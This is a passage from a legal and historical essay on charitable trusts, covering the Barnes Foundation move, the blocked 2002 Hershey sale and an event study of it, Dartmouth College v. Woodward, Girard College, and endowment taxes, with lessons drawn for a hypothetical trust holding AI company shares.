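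Opponents asked Ott to reopen the case in 2007. He found that neither the Friends of the Barnes Foundation, a citizens' group, nor the county government had standing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Judge again rejects foes of Barnes move*, 2008). The Friends tried again in 2011, relying on comments in a documentary about the move to argue that a former attorney general had failed in his duty to defend Barnes's terms. Ott refused again.

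State lawmakers had also budgeted roughly $100 million for the new building (Zaller, *The Barnes Foundation rulings (Part 2)*). Ott held in 2011 that this funding was not new evidence (Art Law Report, 2011). Richard Feudale, a lawyer who brought his own challenge, argued that the lawmakers had unconstitutionally encouraged a breach of trust. The Superior Court did not decide this question either, because Feudale had no standing (Midpage, *In re Barnes Foundation*, 2013).

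These challenges were expensive to bring. Ott ordered the Friends to pay $25,000 towards the foundation's legal fees and Feudale to pay $15,000, although the Superior Court later cancelled the order against Feudale. Barnes had offered to pay the legal fees of citizens who enforced his ban on parties, but he made no such offer to anyone defending the gallery's location.

The new gallery opened in May 2012. Barnes's terms had kept the collection in Lower Merion for 61 years after his death, almost ten of them after the trustees filed their 2002 petition. The plan for the old site changed after the move, and in 2017 the foundation agreed to lease the old building and the arboretum to Saint Joseph's University for $100 a year, according to ArtsJournal's *Barnes Foundation to Subdivide Offloads Costs of Lower Merion Properties* (2018). The university would pay for upkeep and at least $5 million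 of improvements.

In July 2023 the court permanently relaxed the ban on loans. The foundation may now have up to 20 paintings away from their usual places at once. Artdaily's *The Barnes Foundation loosens its straitjacket* puts the limit for each painting at 15 months in any 30, while Center for Art Law (2023) puts it at 12 months. The court considered such loans consistent with Barnes's educational mission, according to Barnes Foundation (2023). The foundation seems to have pursued the change quietly, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted. The court denied standing to Feudale, who had objected, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania refused to hear his appeal in *In Re* (2024), which appears to be the latest ruling in the litigation.

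### Was there a cheaper remedy?

Defenders of the move can argue that a bankrupt foundation would have kept none of Barnes's terms. Under his own plan for what should happen if the foundation failed, the collection would have gone to another institution in the area, which might have broken up the ensembles. The move kept them together and let the foundation go on teaching. It also put the gallery within easier reach of the "plain people" Barnes had wanted to educate, few of whom lived in Lower Merion. Ott had a record of taking founders' wishes seriously, since he had tried to uphold them in the disputes over Munich, fundraising parties and de Mazia's trust, and the Superior Court had overruled him each time.

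Critics reply that the funders created the necessity Ott relied on by attaching conditions to their $150 million. If the money had come without conditions, the foundation could probably have stayed where it was, and Goldman thought a court would almost certainly have refused the move. Goldman wanted the gallery in Philadelphia because it would be a short walk from his apartment, but he concluded that Barnes would have resisted. Barnes had fought the city's elite for much of his life and routinely refused to lend pictures to its museum. On this view, wealthy outsiders bought a change that Barnes had ruled out, and the official who should have opposed it helped them.

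The two sides differ most on whether the foundation could have survived in Lower Merion with less money or a smaller change. Ott's $50 million target would produce about $2.5 million a year at a 5% payout. The students' side valued Ker-Feal at about $16 million, so the foundation would have had to raise the remaining $34 million from stored art.

Robert Zaller, a persistent critic of the move, argued in Broad Street Review that the real deficit was at most half what the foundation claimed, and that $20–25 million would have been enough. If he was right, the trustees could have raised most of that sum by selling Ker-Feal.

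The foundation had also made little effort to raise money in other ways. In 1994 Stefan's court found no history of effective fundraising. Ten years later, Lower Merion's commissioners voted 14–0 to ask the foundation to stay, but the trustees were not interested in negotiating. Ott wrote that "we will never know" whether the two sides could have reached a deal. The county later proposed its own rescue. Zaller believed it would have made the foundation solvent at no cost to taxpayers, but Ott did not consider it because the county had no standing.

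The evidence that the foundation was in financial trouble is therefore stronger than the evidence that only the move could save it. Ott had demanded proof that the move was the least drastic remedy, then approved it without learning whether a local deal was possible. Zaller's figures don't settle the question either, because nobody with the power to demand the foundation's records used those records to check the figures. The attorney general could have done so before the first hearing.

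### How a rescuer sets the terms

A trust that can't pay its bills has to ask a court to relax its terms, but the court doesn't choose who offers to help. The trustees and the funders had settled the main terms of the Barnes rescue before Ott heard any evidence. He could approve the plan, refuse it or ask for more evidence, but he could not make the trustees negotiate with Lower Merion or make the three foundations drop their conditions. If he had refused, the Barnes would have kept its deficit and might have lost the offer.

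Even a very rich trust can end up in this position. The Barnes collection was worth billions of dollars, but the deed kept the trustees from selling it, lending it or charging people to see it. An AI benefit trust would face a similar problem if it held shares it could not sell in a company that paid no dividends. Its trustees might run out of money for payments to the public, or even for their own lawyers. The company could then offer them cash in return for looser terms or seats on the trust's board, and the trustees could tell a judge they had no other offer.

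## The Hershey Trust: a blocked sale and what the stock market said it cost

Unlike the Barnes Foundation, the Milton Hershey School Trust in Pennsylvania has usually had more income than it spent, because it controls a large chocolate company. The trust is the closest historical parallel to one holding AI shares. In 2002 its trustees tried to sell the company but gave up after the state's attorney general took them to court.

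### A school that controls a company

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine had no children. In 1909 they signed a deed of trust for a boarding school in Derry Township, where he had built his chocolate factory and the town of Hershey. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff 2008) describes the deed's terms. The school was to admit "poor, healthy, white, male orphans" aged four to eight and teach each of them a trade. Boys from the three nearest counties had priority, followed by those from the rest of Pennsylvania and then the rest of the country. The trust's income was to be "exclusively devoted" to the school. In 1918, after Catherine's death, Hershey gave the trust nearly everything he owned, including company shares worth $60 million. The public learned of the gift five years later from the *New York Times*.

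Later amendments admitted older children, children who had lost a mother instead of a father, children of every race (1970) and girls (1976). Since 1976, children who are not orphans have also qualified if they lack adequate care from a parent.

Hershey made his own Hershey Trust Company the trustee, and its directors also manage the school. He left the trust company's stock to the trust in his will, according to a local judge's opinion that Colins (2002) attached to the appeal ruling *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*. The trust therefore owns its trustee, and the board in effect picks its own successors.

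By 2002 the trust was worth $5.8 billion, 57% of it in Hershey shares. It owned 32% of the company but had 77% of the votes, because some of its shares carried extra votes. The school had 1,300 pupils, according to Education Week (2002), so the trust held about $4.5 million for each.

### Two requests to spend the surplus

In 1963 the trustees asked the Orphans' Court, which supervises trusts in Pennsylvania, to use cy-près so that they could build a hospital. The court let them give $50 million to Pennsylvania State University for a medical centre in Hershey, although the deed reserved the income for the school and the school was still running. A deed gives little protection against a change that the trustees and the judge want and the attorney general does not oppose. The medical centre is still open (Penn State, *Hershey Medical Center Board of Directors announces leadership transition*,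 2026).

In 1999 the trustees tried again. They had built up $750 million in unspent income and wanted to spend $25 million a year on an institute to study the problems of needy children. Judge Warren Morgan refused because he thought the Hersheys had wanted to care for "as many children at the School as the income will permit" and had not intended such an institute. To support their request, the trustees had formally stated that the trust had more money than the school would ever need, and Morgan quoted this statement back to them three years later.

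### Eight weeks in 2002

The fall in technology shares and the collapse of Enron made the trustees worry about depending on one company. They wanted to diversify by spreading the trust's money across many investments. Suppose ten companies have the same expected return and equally variable, independent results. A fund split equally among them has the same expected return as a fund holding only one, but its typical swing, measured by the standard deviation, is about a third as large. The benefit is smaller in practice because real companies partly rise and fall together. Even so, the trustees' adviser testified that their portfolio was "twice as risky as the typical college" fund. In December 2001 the office of Mike Fisher, the attorney general, had reportedly urged them to diversify.

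On July 25, 2002, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the trustees planned to sell the company. Its shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 that day. Its chief executive had tears in his eyes when he told staff. Within a week the school's alumni association had asked Fisher to remove the trustees, and six former trustees had publicly opposed the sale. Fisher, the Republican candidate for governor that November, also opposed it, as did his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell. On August 2 residents held a rally, and signs reading "Don't Shut Down Chocolate Town" appeared in front gardens.

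Fisher met several trustees on August 6 and urged them to find another way to diversify. They discussed his proposals the next day and decided to continue pursuing a sale. On August 12 he asked the Orphans' Court to make any sale subject to its approval, and on August 23 he asked for an injunction to stop the trustees from committing to one in the meantime. Morgan heard the request on September 3 and granted it the next day, although many legal observers had expected him to refuse. The trustees appealed on September 5, and the Commonwealth Court heard the case on September 11.

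Bids were due by September 14. The chewing-gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion in cash and shares, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion, or about $75 a share. By the time the 17 trustees met on September 17, their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. After ten hours they voted 10 to 7 to reject every bid. The next day the appeals court upheld the injunction by four votes to one, and Hershey's shares closed at $65.

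Fisher ran television advertisements saying he had saved more than 6,000 jobs, but lost the election by almost ten points. A week later he announced that ten trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Four new members, all from central Pennsylvania, would join the board.

### Why the judge stopped the sale

The deed gave the trustees "full power and authority" over investments and did not require them to keep the company. Fisher's lawyers conceded that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified, but argued that it had no urgent need to sell and that a sale could seriously harm the town.

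Morgan agreed. He reasoned that the general public benefits from every charitable trust, so the attorney general may ask whether trustees are using a power against the public interest, even if the power is lawful. A former Hershey chief executive had testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and might close factories. The trustees could still sell after a delay, but a completed sale would be hard to undo. Morgan also noted that Pennsylvania had not required trusts this old to diversify.

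He doubted that the sale fitted Hershey's wishes, since Hershey had kept control of the company from 1918 until his death in 1945. But Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* reports that Hershey considered selling the company more than once and meant his wealth to serve the orphans first.

The trustees argued that the school benefits the public by looking after orphans, and that wages at a company the trust owns are not part of its charitable purpose. Judge Pellegrini, who dissented on appeal, thought that the attorney general had to use his powers to serve the founder's wishes and was not a "co-trustee". Pellegrini saw no legal basis for the attorney general to step in before the trustees had agreed to a sale.

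Colins, writing for the majority, called this an important question but did not decide it. Because the injunction was temporary, the majority asked only whether Morgan had apparently reasonable grounds for granting it. The trustees had already dropped the sale, so no court made a final ruling on whether an attorney general can block a lawful sale to protect a town.

### A new rule for trusts that control companies

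The legislature then strengthened the attorney general's position. On November 6, 2002, the governor signed a law that Fisher's office had begun drafting in August. It requires trustees of charitable trusts to consider a major business's economic effect on the community when they make investment decisions. Trustees must also notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling a controlling interest in a listed company that the trust received from its settlor.

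If the attorney general challenges the sale, the trustees must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it is necessary, either to keep the company viable and prevent a significant loss of trust assets or to avoid harm to the trust's charitable purpose. The Hershey trustees could hardly have passed this test in 2002, however good the price, because the company was healthy and the school had money to spare. The state senate's majority leader explained the law by saying, "We have to be active and protect our economic assets", but the shares belonged to the trust.

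The law left the trust with all its assets and the duty to use them for needy children. But the deed had put the trustees in charge of investments, and they could no longer make the most important investment decision without the risk of having to defend it in court. If a founder gave a controlling stake in a listed AI company to a trust under Pennsylvania law, the same rule would bind the trustees, whatever powers the deed gave them.

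### What the share price measured

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study of the failed sale to estimate what the trust's control of the company cost. An event study estimates how much a piece of news changes a company's value. It assumes that share prices quickly reflect new public information and that, over short periods, a company's shares move in a stable relationship with the market.

They first compared Hershey's daily returns with those of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the 100 trading days before the announcement. This gave them a formula for Hershey's expected return on any day:

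expected return = *λ* + *φ* × market return

Here *λ* is Hershey's expected return when the market does not move, and *φ* is how strongly its shares follow the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, or the part that the market's movement does not explain. Klick and Sitkoff divided the abnormal return by its standard deviation over the earlier 100 days, about 1.2%. Under their assumptions, a ratio above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance on 5% of days.

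| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Newspaper reports the planned sale | +25.3% | −0.2% | +25.5% | 21.3 |
| September 4 | Judge grants the injunction | −4.1% | +0.6% | −4.7% | −3.9 |
| September 5 | Trustees appeal | +2.5% | −0.6% | +3.0% | 2.5 |
| September 18 | Trustees have abandoned the sale | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% | −9.8 |

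The rebound on September 5 may have come from press reports that the trustees would probably win their appeal. (Some figures do not subtract exactly because of rounding.)

Klick and Sitkoff got similar results when they changed the comparison period and when they allowed for a strike at Hershey that spring. Of the six competitors they checked, Cadbury, Tootsie Roll and ConAgra also had unusual gains on July 25, so other news may have lifted food shares that day. Allowing for those gains reduces Hershey's abnormal return from 25.5% to 22.6%. They also calculated abnormal returns for 600 randomly chosen days to see how often Hershey's shares moved sharply anyway. By that standard, the moves after the announcement and the cancellation were still clearly unusual, but the effect of the injunction became uncertain.

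They multiplied 25.5% by the company's market value of $10.7 billion to estimate a gain of $2.7 billion, of which the trust's share was about $850 million. But $10.7 billion was the company's value after the jump, and the percentage should apply to its value before the jump. At $62.50 a share, the company was worth about $8.5 billion, so the gain was about $2.2 billion and the trust's share about $700 million. With the 22.6% figure, these amounts fall to about $1.9 billion and $620 million.

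### Was the money really lost?

Klick and Sitkoff call the trust's $850 million loss an agency cost, a loss that arises when people manage property for others and have little to gain from managing it well. The trustees held 77% of the votes, so they could have made the managers run the company better. Klick and Sitkoff argue that if the trustees had done so, news of a sale should not have raised the share price so much.

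The price might also have risen because buyers pay extra for control, or because a merger would have saved money. Klick and Sitkoff accept that they cannot rule out these explanations, although no buyer had come forward on July 25. This matters for their claim that blocking the sale destroyed wealth, because if Wrigley was overpaying, its shareholders would have lost what Hershey's gained, and society would have lost nothing when the sale collapsed. The trust would have received the higher price either way. Wrigley's bid was $26.50 a share above the price before the announcement, a premium worth roughly $1.2 billion to the trust.

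A study of one company also cannot separate the general weaknesses of charitable trustees from the faults of this board. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim that other trusts waste as much.

It is less clear that the children lost anything. The school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963, and the trustees might have saved the extra money from a sale too. Klick and Sitkoff think the trust's surplus was part of the problem, because it gave the trustees little reason to earn more and let Fisher block a sale without putting the school at risk. They suggest using cy-près so that such surpluses can be spent, for example on opening similar schools elsewhere.

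The share price did not measure what the company meant to the town. August Memmi, a Derry Township supervisor, told Florida Trend that if Hershey left, "we lose that identity". Klick and Sitkoff reply that $850 million is about $67,000 for each of the town's 12,771 residents. The corrected figure is about $55,000. They add that the trustees could have sold the company and given residents the gain in cash if the law had allowed them to help the town. The cash would have given residents some compensation, but it would not have replaced the identity Memmi described.

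### Jobs, alumni and later bidders

Blocking the sale did not protect jobs for long. In early 2007 Hershey announced it would lay off 1,500 workers (12% of its workforce), close a third of its assembly lines and open a factory in Mexico. Nobody can know whether Wrigley would have kept its promise about the local factories. Later in 2007 the trust replaced several of the company's directors but repeated that it would not give up control, which ended informal merger talks with Cadbury.

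Hershey tried to buy Cadbury in 2010, but Kraft outbid it, according to Econlib. Kraft later put much of that business into a new company, Mondelez, and Hershey rejected Mondelez's own approaches.

Meanwhile the alumni association, which former pupils had formed in 1930 at Milton Hershey's direction, was trying to enforce the trust in court. Around 1990 it had complained that the trustees were diverting resources from needy children, and the attorney general's office investigated. The resulting agreement, described in *In Re Milton Hershey School* (Pellegrini 2005), prohibited conflicts of interest and other conduct that could harm the children. Fisher had announced the agreement in July 2002, at the same time as his opposition to the sale. In 2003 his office and the trustees largely cancelled it with a new agreement, and the association sued to restore the original.

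Pellegrini, writing this time for a 4–3 majority, held that the association could sue because its long ties with the school and its role in uncovering the problems gave it a special interest in the trust. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed in December 2006 because the deed did not mention the association, which would gain or lose nothing from the case. The judges did not want a "shadow board" of graduates challenging the trustees. After the ruling, the attorney general and the trustees could make a reform agreement and then undo it, and the association could not ask a judge to review their decision. Attorneys general from Massachusetts, Maine, New Hampshire and North Dakota had supported the appeal, according to the list of lawyers in the court's opinion, *In re Milton Hershey School* (2006).

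In October 2020 a judge approved the school's plan to expand its work by spending $350 million on six free early childhood centres. Critics argued that there were still needy children the trust could board. The boarding school was still operating in November 2026 (Milton Hershey School, 2026). Tiarsmith (2026), in *In 1918, Milton Hershey Quietly Put About $60 Million In Stock*, put the trust's assets at about $23.6 billion in October and reported that it still controlled the company.

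### The risk of holding one company's shares

The trust is now worth about four times what it was in 2002, but that growth does not prove that blocking the sale was worth the risk. The trust has at times since depended even more heavily on Hershey than it did then. In July 2016, during another round of reform at the trust, Fortune (2016) reported that the company made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments. Sitkoff told the magazine that the trust was exposing money for needy children to "needless risk".

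American tax law prevents most private foundations from investing this way. Rules adopted in 1969 require them to pay out 5% of their assets each year and limit their stake in any one business. The Hershey trust is exempt because it counts as a "supporting organization", a category that Congress evidently created partly for its benefit. An AI benefit trust might need a similar exemption to hold a large stake in one company.

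An AI benefit trust would have a better reason than the Hershey trust to concentrate its investments. Workers who lose their jobs to AI might need the most help when AI companies are most profitable, so a fund of AI shares could grow along with the need for it, whereas the needs of the orphans Hershey's trust serves do not rise with chocolate sales. This is a reason to own shares in many AI companies, because if the trust owned only one and a competitor overtook it, people could still lose their jobs to AI while the fund shrank.

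The Hershey trustees' voting control caused them more trouble than the size of their investment. A buyer needed the trust's shares to take over the company, so by selling them the trustees would also be deciding who ran a major local employer. A trust that held 5% of an AI company, with no special voting rights, could sell gradually without changing who controlled the company. A trust with most of the votes would have more influence over the company's conduct, but employees and politicians would have much stronger reasons to interfere with a sale.

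## What a legislature may do to a trust under a constitution

Pennsylvania's 2002 law made it harder for the Hershey trustees to sell their shares but did not take the shares away. A legislature could go further and replace a trust's trustees, change its purpose or take its money. In the United States, federal and state constitutions limit such laws, though judges enforce some of the limits less strictly than they did two centuries ago. In Britain, judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

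### Dartmouth College and its two boards

The British Crown chartered Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, in 1769 under trustees who filled their own vacancies. In 1815 the trustees fell out with the college's president, John Wheelock, and removed him. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) recounts how his efforts to return led the state legislature to amend the charter and authorise a new board, which reappointed him. The old trustees refused to accept this, and for a time two institutions, each with its own teachers and students, claimed to be the college.

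According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, the legislature's act of June 1816 increased the number of trustees to 21, let the state's executive appoint the additional ones, and created a board of overseers to control the trustees' most important decisions. The college would have kept its buildings and gone on teaching, but the state's politicians would have had the final say.

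The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's secretary, who had sided with the state and kept the records and the seal. They lost in New Hampshire, but in February 1819 the US Supreme Court ruled for them 5–1 in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*. The Constitution's Contract Clause forbids any state to pass a law "impairing the obligation of contracts". Chief Justice John Marshall held that the college's charter was a contract and that the American Revolution had not dissolved it.

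The original donors were dead and the students had no enforceable rights under the charter, so it was unclear whose contract the state had broken. Marshall reasoned that the donors had given their money because the charter promised that these trustees and their chosen successors would manage it. He held that the college corporation now stood in the donors' place and could enforce that promise.

Justice Joseph Story agreed with the result, but Cotter explains in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward (1819)* that Story thought a legislature could include a clause in a new charter reserving the power to amend it. States adopted the idea and later wrote such clauses into their general corporation laws. Levy writes in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward 4 Wheaton 518 (1819)* that the court has never overruled the Dartmouth doctrine, but that the doctrine gives little protection to a corporation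 whose charter came with a reserved power. Delaware's corporation law, which governs the OpenAI Foundation, contains such a clause.

A trust has an advantage here because it needs no charter from the state. The school's founder makes her deed with the bank, so the state has no charter in which to reserve a power.

### How the Contract Clause weakened

The turning point was *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934). During the Depression, Minnesota had given homeowners more time to save their houses from foreclosure, even though their lenders' contracts allowed foreclosure sooner. The Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that a state can still protect its people's vital interests after they have made contracts with one another.

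Judges now apply a two-step test, which the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Sveen v. Melin* (2018). They first ask whether the law substantially impairs a contract. If it does, they ask whether the state had a legitimate public purpose and chose an appropriate way to pursue it. *Economic Rights* likens this second step to minimum rational review, the most lenient standard in American constitutional law.

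The court decided the 2018 case at the first step. Mark Sveen had named his wife, Kaye Melin, as the beneficiary of his life insurance. Minnesota then passed a law that automatically cancels such a choice when a couple divorces. Sveen and Melin divorced, he died without changing the policy, and both Melin and his children claimed the money. The court ruled for the children, reasoning that most people in Sveen's position would want this result and that he could have kept Melin as the beneficiary by sending the insurer a form. Only Justice Neil Gorsuch wanted to enforce the clause more strictly, according to Credit Slips' *Keeping up with the Contracts Clause* (2018).

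Suppose a state passed a law that gave the school's million to a hospital after the school's founder had died. Her trustee would have a much better argument than Melin had, because the law would defeat the whole point of the gift and the founder could not undo it by sending in a form. But the state would only have to show that the hospital served the public and that moving the money was a reasonable way to pay for it. It might well succeed if the school was half empty. A judge would have more reason to object if the school was full and the state had run short of money for hospitals.

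The Contract Clause also restrains only the states. It gives a trust no protection against Congress.

### Paying for what the state takes

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government, including Congress, to take private property for public use without "just compensation", which normally means the market price. The same rule applies to the states. If a government seized $10 billion of AI shares from a charitable trust, it would have to pay the trust about $10 billion. The trustees could keep pursuing the same purpose, but they would miss any later rise in the shares' value, which is probably why the founder chose that kind of trust.

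The amendment's protection is less clear when a legislature leaves the money with the trustees but gives the trust a new purpose. The trustees have no personal stake in the fund, and the public still benefits from it. A state could therefore argue that it has taken nothing from anyone and owes no compensation.

Courts do not normally treat a tax as a taking. Supporters of Senator Sanders's bill call its levy on AI companies' shares a tax. An opponent would cite a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that the government had taken property when it required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. A court would have to decide whether a levy in shares is more like an ordinary tax or the requirement in the raisin case.

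### A $1,000 gift to a Massachusetts library

Some state courts have given trusts more protection than this. In *Cary Library v. Bliss*, Knowlton describes how Maria Cary offered Lexington, Massachusetts, $1,000 in 1867 to buy books for a free public library. The town's elected officials, its school committee and its settled ministers were to be trustees and invest the money. The town accepted and founded the library.

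The state legislature later let the town transfer the library and its funds to a new corporation. The transfer would have left the town with no connection to the library and no right to reports on its investments. The town voted in favour, and the corporation claimed the property.

In *Cary Library v. Bliss* (1890), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the corporation had not acquired the trust property, even though the legislature, the town and the corporation had all agreed to the change. The existing trustees could still do what Cary had asked, and the court noted that English courts had never allowed such a change to a workable trust without the donor's consent. It treated Cary's $1,000 gift, once accepted, as a contract that the statute impaired. The court also rejected the corporation's other argument, that it had taken the money by eminent domain (the government's power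 to buy property compulsorily).

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court later read its own rule narrowly in *Ware v. City of Fitchburg*. Gardner Burbank had left most of his estate to the city of Fitchburg to found a hospital, and the legislature chose a corporation to run it. The city objected that lawmakers were replacing one trustee with another, which it said was a job for judges. The court upheld the statute because the city still owned the fund and had to act through somebody, and because Burbank, unlike Cary, had not prescribed how the city should run the charity.

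Other states give lawmakers more room. In the 1860s, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Connecticut's legislature could order the sale of land left to charity, just as an English court could. A founder's protection therefore depends partly on which state's law governs her trust.

### Stephen Girard's orphans

Girard, a French-born merchant and banker, was one of the richest men in America when he died in 1831. He left most of his fortune in trust to the city of Philadelphia for a boarding school that would admit "as many poor white male orphans" as its income could support. Boys had to be between six and ten years old to enter. Girard also barred ministers of any religion from entering the grounds.

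Girard's relatives challenged his will. Their lawyer was Daniel Webster, who had won Dartmouth's case, and he told the Supreme Court that a school closed to the clergy could not be a charity. Story, writing for the court, upheld the trust in the 1844 ruling that let courts enforce charitable trusts without a statute. The school, Girard College, opened in 1848.

In 1869 Pennsylvania's legislature transferred management of Girard's trust from Philadelphia's councils to a new Board of Directors of City Trusts. The state's Supreme Court upheld the transfer in *Philadelphia v. Fox* (1870). It reasoned that the legislature had created the city and so could decide which officials acted for it, and that the trust's purpose had not changed. The legislature had this power over the trust because Girard had chosen a city as his trustee. New Hampshire had tried something similar at Dartmouth and lost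 because private trustees ran the college.

His choice also brought the trust under the constitutional rules that bind governments. In February 1954 two Black boys, William Foust and Robert Felder, applied to the school. They met every condition except race, and the board turned them away. The state and the city both supported the boys in court, but Pennsylvania's judges upheld the exclusion because it was in the will. In 1957 the US Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the board was a state agency, so even though it was acting as a trustee, its refusal was racial discrimination by the state, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids.

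To keep the boys out, the local court that supervised the trust replaced the board with private trustees, because the Fourteenth Amendment does not bind private people. Pennsylvania's highest court approved, and in 1958 the US Supreme Court declined to step in. Protesters picketed the school for months in 1965, and a new group of Black boys sued with the support of the state and the city. In 1968 a federal appeals court ruled for them, holding that a state still takes part in discrimination when its court appoints new trustees so that a school can go on excluding Black children. The first Black pupils arrived that September.

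Nobody had shown that Girard's racial condition was impossible or wasteful to carry out. The school had plenty of money, and poor white orphans still applied. Ordinary cy-près would not have helped Foust and Felder, because a court using it starts from what the founder wanted. The federal judges did not consider what Girard wanted, because no founder can require a state to break the Constitution. They removed one unlawful condition and left the rest of the trust in place. Even so, the condition lasted fourteen years after the boys applied.

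### New York spends Empire's value

Lawmakers can sometimes redirect a charity's money without seizing it, because the charity needs their permission. Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield, a non-profit health insurer in New York, wanted to become a for-profit company. The state originally planned to put the proceeds into a charitable foundation, as several other states had done with similar conversions. The foundation would have invested the money and spent the returns each year on health care.

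In January 2002 the legislature approved the conversion on different terms, with 95% of the money going to state health programmes and 5% to a foundation. California Healthline's *Use of Empire Blue Cross Blue Shield Conversion Funds Debated* put the total at $1.1 billion and reported that about $700 million would pay for raises, largely for members of a powerful union. Consumers Union's *CU Calls On NY Attorney General & Insurance Commissioner* (2002) called this a "staggering loss" for New York and asked the attorney general to block the deal.

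The consumer group and some of Empire's policyholders then sued, arguing that the legislature had passed a special law to benefit one corporation, which the state constitution forbids. In October 2003 a trial judge let that claim proceed (Consumers Union, *New York Supreme Court Allows Suit Challenging Empire Blue Cross Deal*, 2003). In June 2005 the state's highest court dismissed the whole case, finding the allegations legally insufficient to support any claim (Insurance Journal, 2005). By then the expected proceeds had reached as much as $4 billion.

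Empire was a corporation, with no founder's deed to protect. A trust with a clear written purpose would have had stronger arguments, but the case shows that those expected to make them may side with the state. Empire did so because it wanted the conversion. The attorney general's office, the usual guardian of charitable money, represented the state, according to the lawyers listed in the New York Court of Appeals' *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. State* (2005). That left only outsiders to object, and because the money went towards health care, lawmakers could say that it still served the public.

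### Taxes that only a few charities pay

A tax reduces what the trustees can spend without changing the trust deed. In 2017 Congress imposed a 1.4% tax on the investment income of some wealthy private colleges. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to raise the top rate to 21%, but the Senate's draft cut this to 8%, according to TIFF's *Senate Republicans Nix House’s Foundation Tax Increase, Reduce Endowment Tax Tiers*. The 8% top rate became law that July.

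The tax rate depends on a college's investments per student. Foley & Lardner lists the rates as 1.4% for colleges with $500,000 to $750,000 per student, 4% up to $2 million, and 8% above that. According to Dean Dorton, a college with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students owes nothing. Thresholds like these allow lawmakers to tax a few institutions without naming them.

Suppose a college has $10 billion, earns 7% a year and realises all its gains. It would have paid $9.8 million a year in tax at the old rate. It would pay $56 million at 8%, and $147 million at the 21% that the House wanted. If the college also spent 5% of its assets each year, the 8% tax would leave its endowment about 24% smaller after fifty years than with no tax. The tax does not apply to a gain until the college sells the asset, so a college that held rising shares would pay much less.

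The House had also voted to raise the tax on large private foundations, but the Senate dropped the increase. Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, told Fortune (2025) that the increase had really targeted "a handful of large foundations that are nationally known". His state is home to the Lilly Endowment, which holds shares in the drug company Eli Lilly and had almost $80 billion at the end of 2024. An AI benefit trust with tens of billions of dollars in shares would belong to the same small group and could face similar proposals, but it might have no senator who thought of it as a local institution.

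### Tax exemption and the Kamehameha Schools

A government can also threaten to remove a charity's tax exemption, and officials may not need a new statute to do so. On September 3, 2026, the US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposed to deny exemption to any private school that considers race in admissions, scholarships or other programmes. The IRS (2026) estimated that the rule might affect up to 18,000 institutions. The rule would first apply to tax years beginning after May 31, 2027, according to Gibson Dunn's *Treasury and IRS Propose Regulations Denying Tax-Exempt Status to Private Schools* (2026).

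*Trump Administration Aims To Strip Tax Status Of Private Schools* (Tagami, 2026) reported that Kamehameha, a charitable trust in Hawaii, is one of the schools following the proposal. Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, a descendant of the islands' first king, founded it through her will. It gives preference to applicants with Hawaiian ancestry.

The school is also defending that preference in court. Its trustees are private, so a challenger can't rely on the Fourteenth Amendment as Foust and Felder did. But since 1976 the Supreme Court has read an 1866 civil rights law, now section 1981, to forbid racial exclusion by private schools. Congress passed that law before the school existed. A founder therefore can't know that a condition that is lawful when she writes it will stay lawful, even if no later legislature considers her trust.

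In an earlier challenge, a federal appeals court struck down the policy in 2005, then reheard the case and upheld the policy 8–7 the next year. The family that had sued later settled with the school.

On October 20, 2025, Students for Fair Admissions, which won the 2023 Supreme Court case against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, filed a new suit over Kamehameha's admissions policy. The group alleges that Kamehameha admits nobody without Hawaiian ancestry until it has admitted every applicant who has it, which never happens. Students for Fair Admissions (2025) argues that the 2006 ruling allowed the preference only for as long as it was necessary, and that the school can't justify it with current evidence. The group also argues that if section 1981 contains an exception for Native Hawaiians, the exception is unconstitutional. The school's trustees told Fortune (2025) that they were confident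 their policy "aligns with established law".

The court has not yet decided whether the policy is legal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Students for Fair Admissions v. Trustees of the Estate* records that in January 2026 Judge Micah Smith planned to hear arguments about standing first. *Judge Questions Discrimination Claims In Kamehameha Admissions Lawsuit* (Lovell, 2026) reports that he questioned the plaintiffs' case in early December and that, on the evidence so far, the two teenagers suing had not been "denied an equal opportunity to compete". He then put off ruling on the school's request to dismiss the suit, *Federal judge defers Kamehameha Schools' request to dismiss admissions lawsuit* (Ordonio, 2026) reported on December 7.

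If the plaintiffs eventually win, the trust will keep its land and money and go on running schools, but it will no longer be able to reserve those schools for the people its trustees believe Bishop meant to help. An AI benefit trust that favoured one nationality or ethnic group could face the same kind of claim.

### Parliament's power in the United Kingdom

Marshall drew the contrast with Britain in the Dartmouth case. He wrote that Parliament was in theory "omnipotent" and could have cancelled the college's charter before independence, although doing so would have shocked the public. Parliament can still give any trust a new purpose, replace its trustees or take its property, and it does not have to pay compensation.

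Under the Human Rights Act 1998, judges can declare that a statute violates the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property. The statute stays in force unless Parliament or the government changes it. Trustees have a better chance to object while the bill is still before Parliament. If the bill singles out their trust, they can usually petition against it and argue their case before a committee.

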